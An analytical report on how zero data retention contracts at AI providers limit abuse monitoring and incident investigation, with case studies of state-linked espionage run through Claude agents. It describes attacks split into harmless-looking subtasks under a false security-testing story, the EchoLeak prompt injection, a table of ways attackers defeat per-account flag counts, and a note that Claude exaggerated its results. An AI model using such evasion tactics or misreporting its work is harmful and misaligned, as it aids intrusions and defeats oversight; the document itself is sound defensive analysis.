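# Zero data retention and the detection of serious AI incidents

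## How AI providers find out that something has gone wrong

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the company running an AI model does not, with some exceptions, store a business customer's prompts or the model's answers after returning the answer. Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for the term because their prompts often contain confidential material. Model providers, which develop models and offer them to others (Anthropic and OpenAI, for example), use stored prompts and answers to help spot misuse, stolen accounts, and AI agents (systems that carry out a task by taking actions themselves) that go beyond what their users asked for. A provider that stores nothing has less evidence to work from, both while a problem is under way and afterwards.

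### From the customer's software to the model and back

Suppose a lawyer asks her firm's AI assistant to summarise a witness statement. The firm is the customer, and the assistant is ordinary software that the firm built or bought. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the lawyer's question, the statement and any earlier turns of the conversation. It usually has to resend the earlier turns each time because the models are "stateless", as Microsoft's documentation puts it, meaning that no prompt or answer stays in the model.

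A customer can keep a complete record of its AI use even when the model provider retains nothing. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) describes the assistant that Salesforce, a maker of business software, sells to companies. Its audit trail can record prompts and answers in the customer's own data store for as long as the customer chooses, while the outside model provider keeps neither.

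The software sends the prompt and a secret key through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another). The provider uses the key to identify which account to bill. The key normally identifies the firm, not the individual lawyer. If a thief uses it, the requests look to the provider as if they came from the firm.

Some customers send requests straight to the model provider, while others go through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's. This choice affects who can keep a copy of the prompts and answers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models inside its own Azure cloud and states that customers' prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Anthropic's Claude models through two services. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data for customers of Claude Platform on AWS,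 while Amazon processes it for customers of Amazon Bedrock.

While the model computes its answer, the prompt stays in the memory of the machines that run it. With prompt caching, a machine keeps intermediate results for longer so that the next prompt with the same opening runs faster, and OpenAI may keep these results, encrypted, for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also stores two other kinds of data. It keeps abuse monitoring logs for its own use, by default for up to 30 days, and these can contain prompts, answers and the results of automated checks. It stores application state, such as saved conversations and uploaded files, for the customer, typically until the customer deletes it.

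The assistant may also use tools, for instance by querying a database on another company's server. Whoever runs the tool then receives part of the text, and both OpenAI and Anthropic warn customers that their retention terms do not bind these third parties. The firm's software can also log the answer when it comes back. An agent repeats this loop many times for a single task, so one instruction from the lawyer could leave many records, or none if nobody logs anything.

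### Four promises about the same text

AI companies make four different promises about this data, and it is easy to hear one of them as all four.

A provider that promises not to train on customer data may still store it. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but by default it records prompts in its abuse monitoring logs.

Zero data retention is a promise not to store data. Anthropic says it does not store prompts or responses "at rest", meaning on disk or other durable storage, after returning the response. However, keeping data only in memory does not always make a feature eligible. Anthropic's message threads feature holds a conversation only in encrypted memory and deletes it within an hour of its last use, but Anthropic still lists the feature as ineligible for zero retention.

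Human review, in which a person at the provider or the customer reads the content, is separate from storage and automated review. Under one arrangement, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs but bars its staff from reading them unless the law requires it. Providers can also review content automatically without storing it. For example, Microsoft lets some customers opt out of storage and human review for abuse monitoring, but may still run AI models over each prompt as it passes through.

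The promise not to share data with third parties depends on who counts as a third party. Amazon Bedrock's settings illustrate this because they treat storing, reading and sharing data separately. AWS's *Data retention* lists four modes, which a customer can set for an account or a single project.

| Mode | Does AWS store content? | May AWS staff read it? | Does the model provider receive it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
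| none | No | No | No |
| default | Depends on the model | No | No |
| aws_review | Depends on the model; up to 30 days where the model requires review | Yes, where the model provider requires human review | No |
| provider_data_share (legacy) | As for aws_review | As for aws_review | No, despite the name |

Claude Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, which are among Anthropic's most capable models, run only under the last two modes unless the customer has special approval. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, but Amazon's staff do the reviewing and Anthropic receives none of the text. A customer's prompts can therefore be stored, and perhaps read, without breaking the promise not to share them with the model provider. As a result, Anthropic does not see the evidence, even though it knows the models best.

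### Checks on one request and checks on many

Abuse monitoring is a provider's checking of traffic for prohibited or dangerous use. The basic tool is the safety classifier, an automated system that scores a request or an answer for signs of harm. A classifier can work as a single-request check, which looks at one request and its answer, blocks or flags them if necessary, and keeps nothing afterwards, so it fits easily with zero retention. OpenAI states in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually.

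Microsoft describes a fuller process for the OpenAI models on its platform. Classifiers flag harmful text in prompts and answers and rate its severity. Another system scores the customer's behaviour over time, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether it seems deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get a model past its safety rules) raise the score. An AI model may then check a sample of the flagged text, and if its confidence is too low, a Microsoft employee may read the text and decide. Microsoft emails the customer when it has confirmed abuse. Except in severe or recurring cases, the customer usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" for customers who have opted out of human review.

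Scoring behaviour over time is a form of cross-request monitoring, which analyses many requests together, over time or across accounts, and so needs some memory of earlier requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Each request looks merely odd on its own, but together they look like an attack. In experiments reported in *Magnet* (2026), checks on single sessions failed because the harmful goal was visible only across several sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a monitor that compared transcripts across users caught distributed attacks earlier than one that read each transcript alone, though an attacker who worked hard at disguise could still partly succeed.

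Providers also choose how much traffic to keep, and Amazon's choice varies by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon by default keeps only classifier-flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, for most OpenAI models on Bedrock. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for that period, except from customers with a temporary exemption. Keeping only flagged traffic exposes far less of the customer's material. But it relies on checking each request on its own, so if every request in an attack looked innocent, Amazon would have no traffic to compare.

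Human review comes last because it is slow and intrusive. A reviewer can clear false alarms and tell a security researcher from a burglar in cases where a score is not enough. Providers limit reviewers' access to conversations in various ways. Anthropic restricts it to a small set of approved staff, who may open a conversation only if a check has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. Their tools prevent copying and export, and every access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

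### Noticing, investigating, attributing, reporting

A serious incident is an event involving a model that leads to grave harm, such as deaths or the breakdown of a power grid. The EU's AI Act defines the kinds of harm that count and requires providers to report such events. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts a broader definition of an AI incident from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. It covers harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment that follows, directly or indirectly, from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Because this definition includes use, a model that works as intended can still cause an incident in a criminal's hands. Providers would learn of such events through post-market monitoring, which means gathering information on a model's behaviour and effects after its release.

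Dealing with an incident involves four tasks, and each needs different records.

The signal that alerts a provider to a problem need not contain any text. A classifier can flag a request as it is processed, and a victim can contact the provider. Usage figures can also help. OpenAI treats usage statistics and billing information as separate from customer content, so a sudden jump in a firm's traffic should still be visible when the provider stores no prompts, although it would not reveal what anyone was asking for. If the harm is visible only in the combination of many requests, the provider needs stored content, or at least something derived from it, to notice.

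Investigating is the most demanding of the four. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator of an agent incident would want: the standing instructions, the user's prompts, web pages and other outside text that the agent took in, its written reasoning, its answers and actions, the exact model version, and details of the tools it used. Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened, but they do not make clear whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents with agents, adds that the manipulated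 text may exist only briefly, before or while the agent acts, and leave no trace to collect afterwards.

Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible where a zero-retention agreement applies. They suggest that providers could partly make up for this by being strict about who gets such an agreement, which should reduce misuse. That seems right for customers who would misuse a model, but it does little to prevent misuse by someone who has stolen the API key of a bank that passed every check.

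Attributing an incident means establishing who or what was responsible. Metadata, such as times, locations, and account and session identifiers, can tie a request to an account. However, the provider's records typically identify only the firm's key, and only the firm's own sign-in records can identify a particular lawyer. Establishing whether the lawyer asked for the harmful act, a planted instruction in a document caused it, or the agent did it unprompted requires the content as well as the metadata.

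Reporting an incident needs the least text. Ezell and colleagues propose that a report include redacted logs, or only the parts that are not sensitive, while the developer and the business that deploys the agent keep complete logs for investigators who ask. But a report can explain the cause only if someone has found it. A provider that has only an alert can report little more than that a classifier flagged a certain account at a certain time.

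### Why banks, hospitals and law firms ask for zero retention

Much of the resistance to storage comes from rules that customers must follow. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports on talks with more than 100 organisations, including the largest US banks. Many of them work under rules about who may see certain information, such as legally privileged documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Their own reviewers have the training and clearance to read it, but staff at an AI company do not. A company that lets a new vendor store its data also has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Anthropic had a reason to stress these concerns because it was presenting a product designed to meet them, but OpenAI describes much the same objections from its customers.

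Some confidentiality rules do not require zero retention. For patient data in the United States, Anthropic offers an arrangement under HIPAA, the health privacy law, that permits storage with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and it tells customers they do not also need zero retention. Some of the demand for zero retention therefore reflects caution, or promises firms have made to their own clients, more than a legal ban on storage.

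Stored prompts can let a provider recognise a stolen key or explain why an agent went wrong, but they are also a second copy of a client's secrets, held by a company the client may never have heard of. Anthropic argues that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough against the most sophisticated misuse, and that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Many of its customers understood this and still found models with mandatory storage difficult to use. On 19 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for business users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an OpenAI system, then in testing, that would look for patterns across requests and send the company only a narrow alert. Anthropic has since moved closer to its customers' position. Bonifacic (2026)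 reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

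## What zero-retention contracts remove and what they leave

Zero-retention terms remove the provider's ordinary copy of prompts and answers, but the provider can still keep some of it. Anthropic promises not to store the text for eligible features and most models, except when its safety systems flag something or the law requires a copy. Anthropic now calls this arrangement "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a newer arrangement that also covers its most capable models. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 excludes those models, the Fable and Mythos lines, from Legacy ZDR unless the company expressly makes an exception.

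### Who gets the term, and for which traffic

Businesses request zero retention from Anthropic's sales team, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, meaning an account with its own settings. A large company may have several. If a bank whose account has zero retention opens another for a subsidiary, the new account starts on standard terms.

Whether zero retention applies depends on the product as well as the customer. It covers requests through Anthropic's main API and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when used with a business API key. It does not cover the Claude chat apps, the test area in Anthropic's developer console, or Claude for Excel. So when the lawyer from the earlier example puts a witness statement through her firm's own assistant, Anthropic stores nothing. If a colleague pastes the same statement into the Claude app on the firm's Enterprise plan, the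 conversation is stored for as long as the firm's settings allow.

Anthropic is less clear than it should be about what it stores for customers without a zero-retention contract. Its developer documentation says that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for the most capable models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days. Both statements can be true if Anthropic often deletes sooner, but an incident investigator could not count on finding anything.

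OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers two exceptions, both of which need its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the logs and leaves every feature available, including those that save conversations for the customer. Zero Data Retention also keeps content out of the logs, but it overrides any request to save a response. An approved customer can apply one of the two to its whole organisation or choose a different setting for each project. In return, the customer takes responsibility for making its users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. The contract therefore moves some of the monitoring for misuse, along with the records, to the customer.

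Microsoft uses nearly the same name, modified abuse monitoring, for its exemption on Azure. It offers the exemption only to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. An approved customer can check that the exemption is working by looking in its Azure resource's settings for a "ContentLogging" entry with the value "false". The exemption applies to models that Microsoft itself runs, such as OpenAI's. Claude models in Microsoft's catalogue come under Anthropic's terms because Anthropic processes the data.

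On Google Cloud, Google may log prompts for its ordinary models only if the customer uses the standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. This exemption alone does not amount to zero retention, because several features store data until the customer turns them off or stops using them. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* sets out the further steps.

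Amazon Bedrock needs the least paperwork for ordinary models. AWS says it does not retain content from Claude Opus 4.8, for example, whatever mode the customer sets. The customer's setting applies to only one Region (a geographical group of Amazon data centres), but an administrator can write a policy that stops anyone in the company from choosing anything but zero retention. Bedrock then refuses requests to models that require storage.

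The same model can leave very different evidence depending on the platform, as the terms for some widely used models show.

| Model and platform | Content the platform keeps for abuse monitoring | Who may read it | How a customer avoids it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI models on Azure | A sample of prompts and answers, after signs of abuse | Authorised Microsoft employees | Approval from Microsoft |
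| OpenAI flagship models on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Authorised Google employees, for flagged prompts | Approval from OpenAI, project by project |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | No one; the checks are automated | Request through the Amazon account team |
| Google's ordinary models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees | A Master Agreement |
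| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | No one | No action needed |

Microsoft's official description gives no storage period. Singh (2025) told a customer on Microsoft's support forum that the period is up to 30 days (*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). Singh is a Microsoft employee and forum moderator, so the figure was probably right at the time, but it is weaker evidence than a contract term.

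Microsoft gives the most detail about how its reviewers work. They can open only text that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They look up individual requests by ID from secured workstations after a manager approves access, and reviewers for deployments in the European Economic Area are located there. These rules apply to finished products. For generative AI previews on Azure, Microsoft reserves the right to store customer data to monitor for abuse, and its employees may review data that has triggered automated systems.

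The amount of evidence these exemptions remove depends on how much traffic they cover. OpenAI did not give that share when it discussed zero retention in August 2026. Judging by the approval rules, a minority of customers probably qualify, but they are likely to be large, so their share of traffic could be much higher than their share of accounts. Google's default exemption for Master Agreement customers is another reason to think so.

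OpenAI requires customers who want their data stored in Europe to use Zero Data Retention, Modified Abuse Monitoring or one of two other restricted arrangements, so no project that uses its European storage option runs on the default logs. This matters for the EU's rules on serious incidents because European customers are the most likely to choose European storage.

### Features that store text anyway

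Zero retention does not cover features that must store data to work. In batch processing, a customer submits a large set of requests and collects the answers later, and Anthropic keeps that data for 29 days. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It keeps data from its code execution tool, which runs programs in containers on Anthropic's servers, for up to 30 days. For Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts, it keeps full session transcripts until the customer deletes them.

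Zero-retention customers can use features that their arrangement does not cover, and each feature's own storage policy then applies to the data. One developer can therefore send a firm's text outside the arrangement without anyone else in the firm knowing. By contrast, customers on Anthropic's health-privacy arrangement generally get an error message if they call a feature that it does not cover.

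A software update can have the same effect. Unlike the older version, newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool are ineligible for zero retention by default, because they filter results by running code in containers that store data. A developer who wants to stay within zero retention has to switch the filtering off.

An AI agent's tools qualify for zero data retention based on where they run, with little regard to how dangerous their actions are. The tools that let Claude run commands on a computer, edit files or operate a screen are eligible because they run on the customer's machines. An agent with wide powers inside a company's own network can therefore leave no content with Anthropic, while an agent that draws charts in one of Anthropic's containers leaves data for up to 30 days. Investigators would want nearly the reverse, with more data kept on the more dangerous agent.

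OpenAI similarly excludes saved conversations, hosted agents, uploaded files and batches from zero data retention, and keeps their data until the customer deletes it. Even eligible features have small exceptions. For example, a request that runs in the background leaves its response on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it.

By default, Google's Gemini models on Google Cloud keep data derived from prompts to speed up later requests. On supported models, Google may write this data in encrypted form to durable storage for up to 24 hours. Customers can turn this off, but they cannot turn off the logs that come with certain other features. When a model uses Google Search to check its answers, Google keeps the search queries and related context for up to three days, without linking them to a customer. When a model uses Google Maps, Google keeps prompts, context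 and output for 30 days. Google's Deep Research agent keeps session data for seven days unless the customer deletes it sooner.

One of Google's steps for zero retention could also make it harder for a customer to explain an incident. Google Cloud can write a model's requests and responses to a table in the customer's own database. The feature is off by default, and Google tells customers who want zero retention to leave it off. A customer that does so won't have this record of what an agent did unless it logs the same text elsewhere. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, a customer's own log doesn't affect zero retention.

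Zero retention can also remove a record that Anthropic would otherwise make available to the customer. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a company's administrators retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. For Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines, Anthropic keeps transcripts for six years by default, but the Compliance API does not capture those sessions when zero retention is in effect. Unless the company keeps its own logs, there may then be no central record of the session.

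Google uses the term "zero retention" most loosely for a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model labelled "Cyber Permissive". Google may log prompts and responses to this model for up to 30 days, and its automated systems turn them into "anonymized shingles" (short, overlapping fragments of text) to look for patterns of use. Google says that for Master Agreement customers these logs meet zero-retention standards, because they are inside the customer's environment and Google has no right to have people review them. This is a reasonable privacy arrangement, and it keeps far more evidence than the usual one. But a bank comparing offers would find that "zero retention" can mean up to 30 days of logs at one company and none at another.

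### Flagged content and legal duties

The most important exception for serious incidents is Anthropic's clause on flagged content. If the company's automated trust and safety systems flag a chat or session, Anthropic may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years, even for a zero-retention customer. A flagged exchange from a bank with zero retention can therefore be kept 23 months longer than an ordinary exchange from a customer with no special terms.

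The clause permits Anthropic to store flagged exchanges but does not require it to, so nobody outside the company can be sure that a particular one still exists. Only traffic that the classifier flagged as harmful at the time can be kept, and a careful attacker's traffic is the least likely to be flagged.

Flagging a request may preserve more than one exchange, because the customer's software usually resends the earlier turns with each new request. A request flagged late in an agent's task could contain most of what came before it, including the documents the agent read and the results of its tools. But software often trims or summarises long histories to save space, and a flagged request contains nothing from later in the task or from other conversations.

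OpenAI's standing exception is much narrower. It scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If a classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review under every arrangement, including zero retention. US law requires companies like OpenAI to report apparent cases. Amazon has a similar exception on Bedrock, under which it may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house for such reports.

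Child sexual abuse imagery is the one type of harm that can still be detected, confirmed, traced and reported under zero retention. A single image is both the offence and the evidence, so checking one request is enough to find it. A reviewer can confirm it by looking, the account shows where it came from, and the law specifies who must be told. Few other serious incidents can be understood from a single request. If an agent helped to shut down part of a power grid, an investigator would probably need dozens of harmless-looking requests to explain how.

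For other types of severe risk, OpenAI can instead use a clause called Safety Retention to withdraw zero retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a particular customer's use of particular models, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. The clause is of limited use for investigating incidents because OpenAI cannot recover text from before the change, so it helps only if the misuse continues. OpenAI must also tell the customer in writing beforehand. A customer whose key was stolen would welcome the notice, but one that was itself misusing the model would have time to stop or move to another provider.

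Microsoft takes a similar but softer approach. If its automated checks on an exempt customer's traffic point to severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further limits. A customer that isn't abusing the service has a strong reason to agree, since its access is at stake, but the text of its earlier requests would still be missing.

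These exceptions also differ in what they would preserve after a single dangerous request. Suppose someone asks a model for help making a nerve agent, and a classifier flags the request. Under plain zero retention, Anthropic may keep the exchange for two years. OpenAI would normally have an alert but not the text. On Azure, an exempt customer would get a warning or lose access, but Microsoft would have no stored copy to review. Keeping less is better for the many customers flagged by mistake but worse for the rare investigation that needs the text.

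### The records that survive

Providers keep records about the content even after it is gone. The following table shows how much each type of record would help with the four tasks that follow an incident.

| Surviving record | Notice | Investigate | Attribute | Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing and token counts | Yes, if usage jumps | Hardly; they show how much, not what | To the account that pays | Scale of use |
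| Timestamps and response times | Yes, if activity comes at odd hours | Put events in order | Only when matched with the customer's sign-in records | Start and end |
| Account identity | No | Shows whom to ask | To the firm, seldom to a person | Names the customer |
| Classifier scores | Yes | Suggest the type of harm, without the text behind it | Only together with account identity | Type and perhaps severity |
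| Flagged prompts and answers | Add little, since the flag came first | Yes, for the flagged part | Sometimes, if the text shows who asked for what | Evidence for the cause |
| Data from ineligible features | Seldom | Yes; transcripts may be the fullest record | Often | Evidence for the cause |

Usage records are the most dependable of those that remain, because a provider needs them to bill customers. When OpenAI's flagship models run on Google Cloud under zero retention, Google still records response times and token counts (a token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one). OpenAI's "system data", which it treats separately from customer content, also includes support requests and profiles of the people who use its services directly. Neither company explicitly mentions timestamps, but both probably keep them, since measuring response times and billing for use seem to require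 them.

A jump in usage is an ambiguous warning sign because a new product launch could cause one. A patient thief could also avoid causing a jump by staying within the customer's normal range. Usage numbers are more useful once someone suspects an incident and wants to know when it began and how large it was.

A small amount of content can remain in the technical records. Developers often give a model a template for its answers, such as a form with named fields, and OpenAI counts these templates as system data. Anthropic caches them for up to 24 hours after their last use and warns health customers not to put patient information in them, because they lack the protections that apply to prompts. An investigator could learn a good deal about a task from a template with fields called "target address" and "exploit", though most templates would reveal little.

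Account identity usually identifies only the customer, not the customer's end users. Anthropic has an optional feature that lets a business register profiles of its end customers, which Anthropic keeps until the business deletes them, even under zero retention. If the business attached the right profile to each request, Anthropic could tell which end customer was behind a flagged request. Without something like this, the provider has to ask the customer. When its checks find a possible violation, AWS emails the account's registered address for information. If nobody replies, AWS may suspend the customer, which stops the harm, but AWS still does not know what happened.

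Classifier scores are the best warning that remains. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its user safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, but it doesn't say for how long. For flagged chats in general, it keeps scores for up to seven years, much longer than the text. OpenAI is less explicit, but its exemptions remove only customer content from the abuse monitoring logs, which suggests that the classifier results stay.

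Providers can do some monitoring across requests by using scores, without storing any text. AWS does this for some of its own models on SageMaker, a separate service for running models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that label harmful content by type and confidence. The system then looks for patterns in these measurements, and no person sees the text. Microsoft must keep something similar on Azure, since it could not otherwise recognise "recurring" abuse by a customer whose prompts it does not store.

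This works only when individual requests look at least slightly suspicious. A hundred weak warnings from one account may justify a closer look, but only if the company records weak warnings as well as strong ones. Anthropic does not specify whether it does.

A provider that keeps only a classifier's scores also cannot recheck the text later. When researchers discover a new method of attack, a provider with 30 days of stored traffic can search it for earlier victims. With only scores, it has to rely on the results of an older classifier that was not designed to detect the new method.

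## Attacks that show only across many requests

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a check that looks at one request and keeps nothing can miss the most serious misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that can be detected only when a classifier examines many requests together. The company has published reports on several espionage operations, and in two of them the attackers split the work among many AI agents. Anthropic has an interest in defending its storage policy, so these two reports are not neutral evidence, but they are detailed enough to distinguish what Anthropic must have learned from the text of prompts from what it could have learned from usage records alone.

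### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

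Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a system to attacking it. The group's software split the rest into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing whether a password worked, and gave each task to a separate instance of Claude without revealing the wider plan. The operators also told Claude they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Real security testers send requests like these every day, so each one looked legitimate on its own.

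Anthropic says the pretence hid the group long enough for it to launch the campaign, but that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the accounts, banned them as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed.

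Anthropic does not list the records that its investigators used, but some of its findings concern only the timing and volume of the traffic. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than any person could work by hand. Far more text went into the model than came out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was sifting through stolen data rather than writing explanations for a human reader. Anthropic concluded from the speed and volume of the traffic that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. A provider with only timestamps and token counts could have seen the same pattern.

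But without the text, Anthropic would not have known what the pattern meant. A company whose agents search its own archives also sends a lot of text at machine speed and gets little back. The text contained the names of the targets, the false story about security testing and the evidence of which break-ins worked. It also showed that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for instance by reporting stolen credentials that did not work. From the pattern alone, Anthropic might have banned some suspiciously busy accounts, but it could not have told the victims that someone had broken in.

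### The operation against roughly 50 organisations

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes the second operation. The operators were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates. They targeted roughly 50 organisations in fields including education, energy, healthcare and government. They took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

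In this operation, a lead AI agent split the work among many subagents, which ran in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials, progress notes and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could continue from the last. Other agents searched security products for unknown flaws, and one of these efforts turned up more than a dozen candidates in one month. Another thirteen agents collected material from websites on a schedule, with nobody present.

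Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 but gives no dates for this case. The operation must have lasted at least a month, given the monthly tally of flaws.

Timestamps alone could have revealed the scheduled collection. Anthropic also describes, as a clue, a long run of calls to a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into readable code. The tool names would be enough to show that pattern, but tool calls are part of the prompts and answers, so a provider that stores no content would normally lose them too. Finding the target lists, stolen credentials and proof of theft requires the text itself.

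*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses this operation to illustrate what single-request checks miss under zero retention. The point is plausible, but the operation is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because Anthropic does not say how it first noticed the operation or that its single-request checks missed it. The saved notes may have made a single-request check easier. When an agent resumes a task, its software usually puts the saved notes into the prompt, so one request could have contained the target list, the stolen credentials and the instructions together. The subagents' requests would have revealed much less.

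The attackers in the September report also used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Except for one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 therefore covers models on which it had not seen this kind of operation, while the weaker models that the attackers did use remain available under zero retention. Anthropic drew the line there because stronger models could do more damage, so the operation is a warning about those models rather than evidence that similar attacks have happened on them.

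Neither account shows that the attackers had zero-retention contracts. Customers have to apply for zero retention, so attackers who sign up themselves would seldom have it. They are more likely to get it by stealing a customer's key. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. The thieves took the keys from customers' systems and never got into Anthropic's own. If any of those customers had zero retention, it also covered the thief's requests.

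### What a count of flags can do

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much a provider can detect from stored classifier scores alone.

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of harmless requests and 20% of attackers' requests. If a million harmless accounts each send 100 requests, they produce 2 million flags. If 100 attackers also send 100 requests each, they produce 2,000 flags, so only about one flag in a thousand comes from an attacker. A team could not realistically review 2 million flags. Blocking every flagged request would not work either, because about 87% of harmless accounts would have at least one request blocked.

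A single flag is weak evidence of an attack, but the number of flags on an account is much more informative. If each request has a 2% chance of being flagged for a harmless account and a 20% chance for an attacker, then in 100 requests the harmless account collects two flags on average and the attacker collects 20. The chance of exactly k flags in 100 requests is C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), where p is the chance that any one request is flagged and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 100. Adding up these chances for every k from 10 to 100 shows that a provider that investigates any account with ten or more flags would investigate about 99.8% of attackers and about 0.0034% of harmless accounts.

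The provider would catch nearly all of the 100 attackers and wrongly flag about 34 of the million harmless accounts. People could review the resulting list of about 134 accounts, roughly three-quarters of which would be real attackers. If the threshold were five flags instead, the provider would wrongly flag about 51,000 harmless accounts.

To detect these attacks by scoring requests, the provider has to store an account number, a date and a score for each request. It can delete the prompt and answer once the customer has the answer. The method suits attacks that send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, since the requests come from one source and each is a little odd. It also fits a strict reading of zero retention, if the customer accepts that scores are not content.

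The calculation assumes that flags are independent, so that one flag on an account doesn't make another more likely. Real flags cluster, because a security firm or a toxicology laboratory may use words that trigger the classifier all day. If the classifier flagged 10% of a harmless security firm's requests, the firm would have about a 55% chance of crossing the threshold, and the provider's list would fill up with such firms.

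Published tests suggest this is a real problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined systems that try to spot AI agents under an attacker's control. At a setting meant to catch 80% of attacks, one detector flagged about 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. When 2% of runs were attacks, it raised about 12 false alarms for each true one. At 0.1%, an estimated one alarm in 250 was true. These figures are for individual runs. Counting alarms per customer would improve them, but it would help least with customers whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

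### What defeats the count

An attacker can defeat the count by changing how the requests arrive or what they look like. Unless otherwise noted, the table uses the same threshold of ten flags in 100 requests.

| What the attacker does | What the count achieves | What would reveal the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends 100 requests from one account, 20% flagged | Catches 99.8% of attackers | Stored scores |
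| Disguises the requests, so that 10% draw flags | Catches 55% | Scores in part, then content |
| Disguises them better, so that 5% draw flags | Catches 3% | Content |
| Makes them look harmless, so that 2% draw flags | Catches no more than chance | Content |
| Splits 100 requests evenly over ten accounts | Catches almost nobody | A link between the accounts, from account records or content |
| Uses the stolen key of a company that sends 10,000 requests a day | Adds 20 flags to the company's usual 200 or so | Unusual metadata, the customer's own records or content |

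With ten requests per account, an account would reach ten flags only if every request were flagged. The provider could lower the threshold to four flags in ten requests and keep false alarms at about 30 per million accounts, but it would then catch only 12% of the attacker's accounts. It would have a 72% chance of catching at least one of the ten. Banning that account would leave the other nine working, and the attacker could open another.

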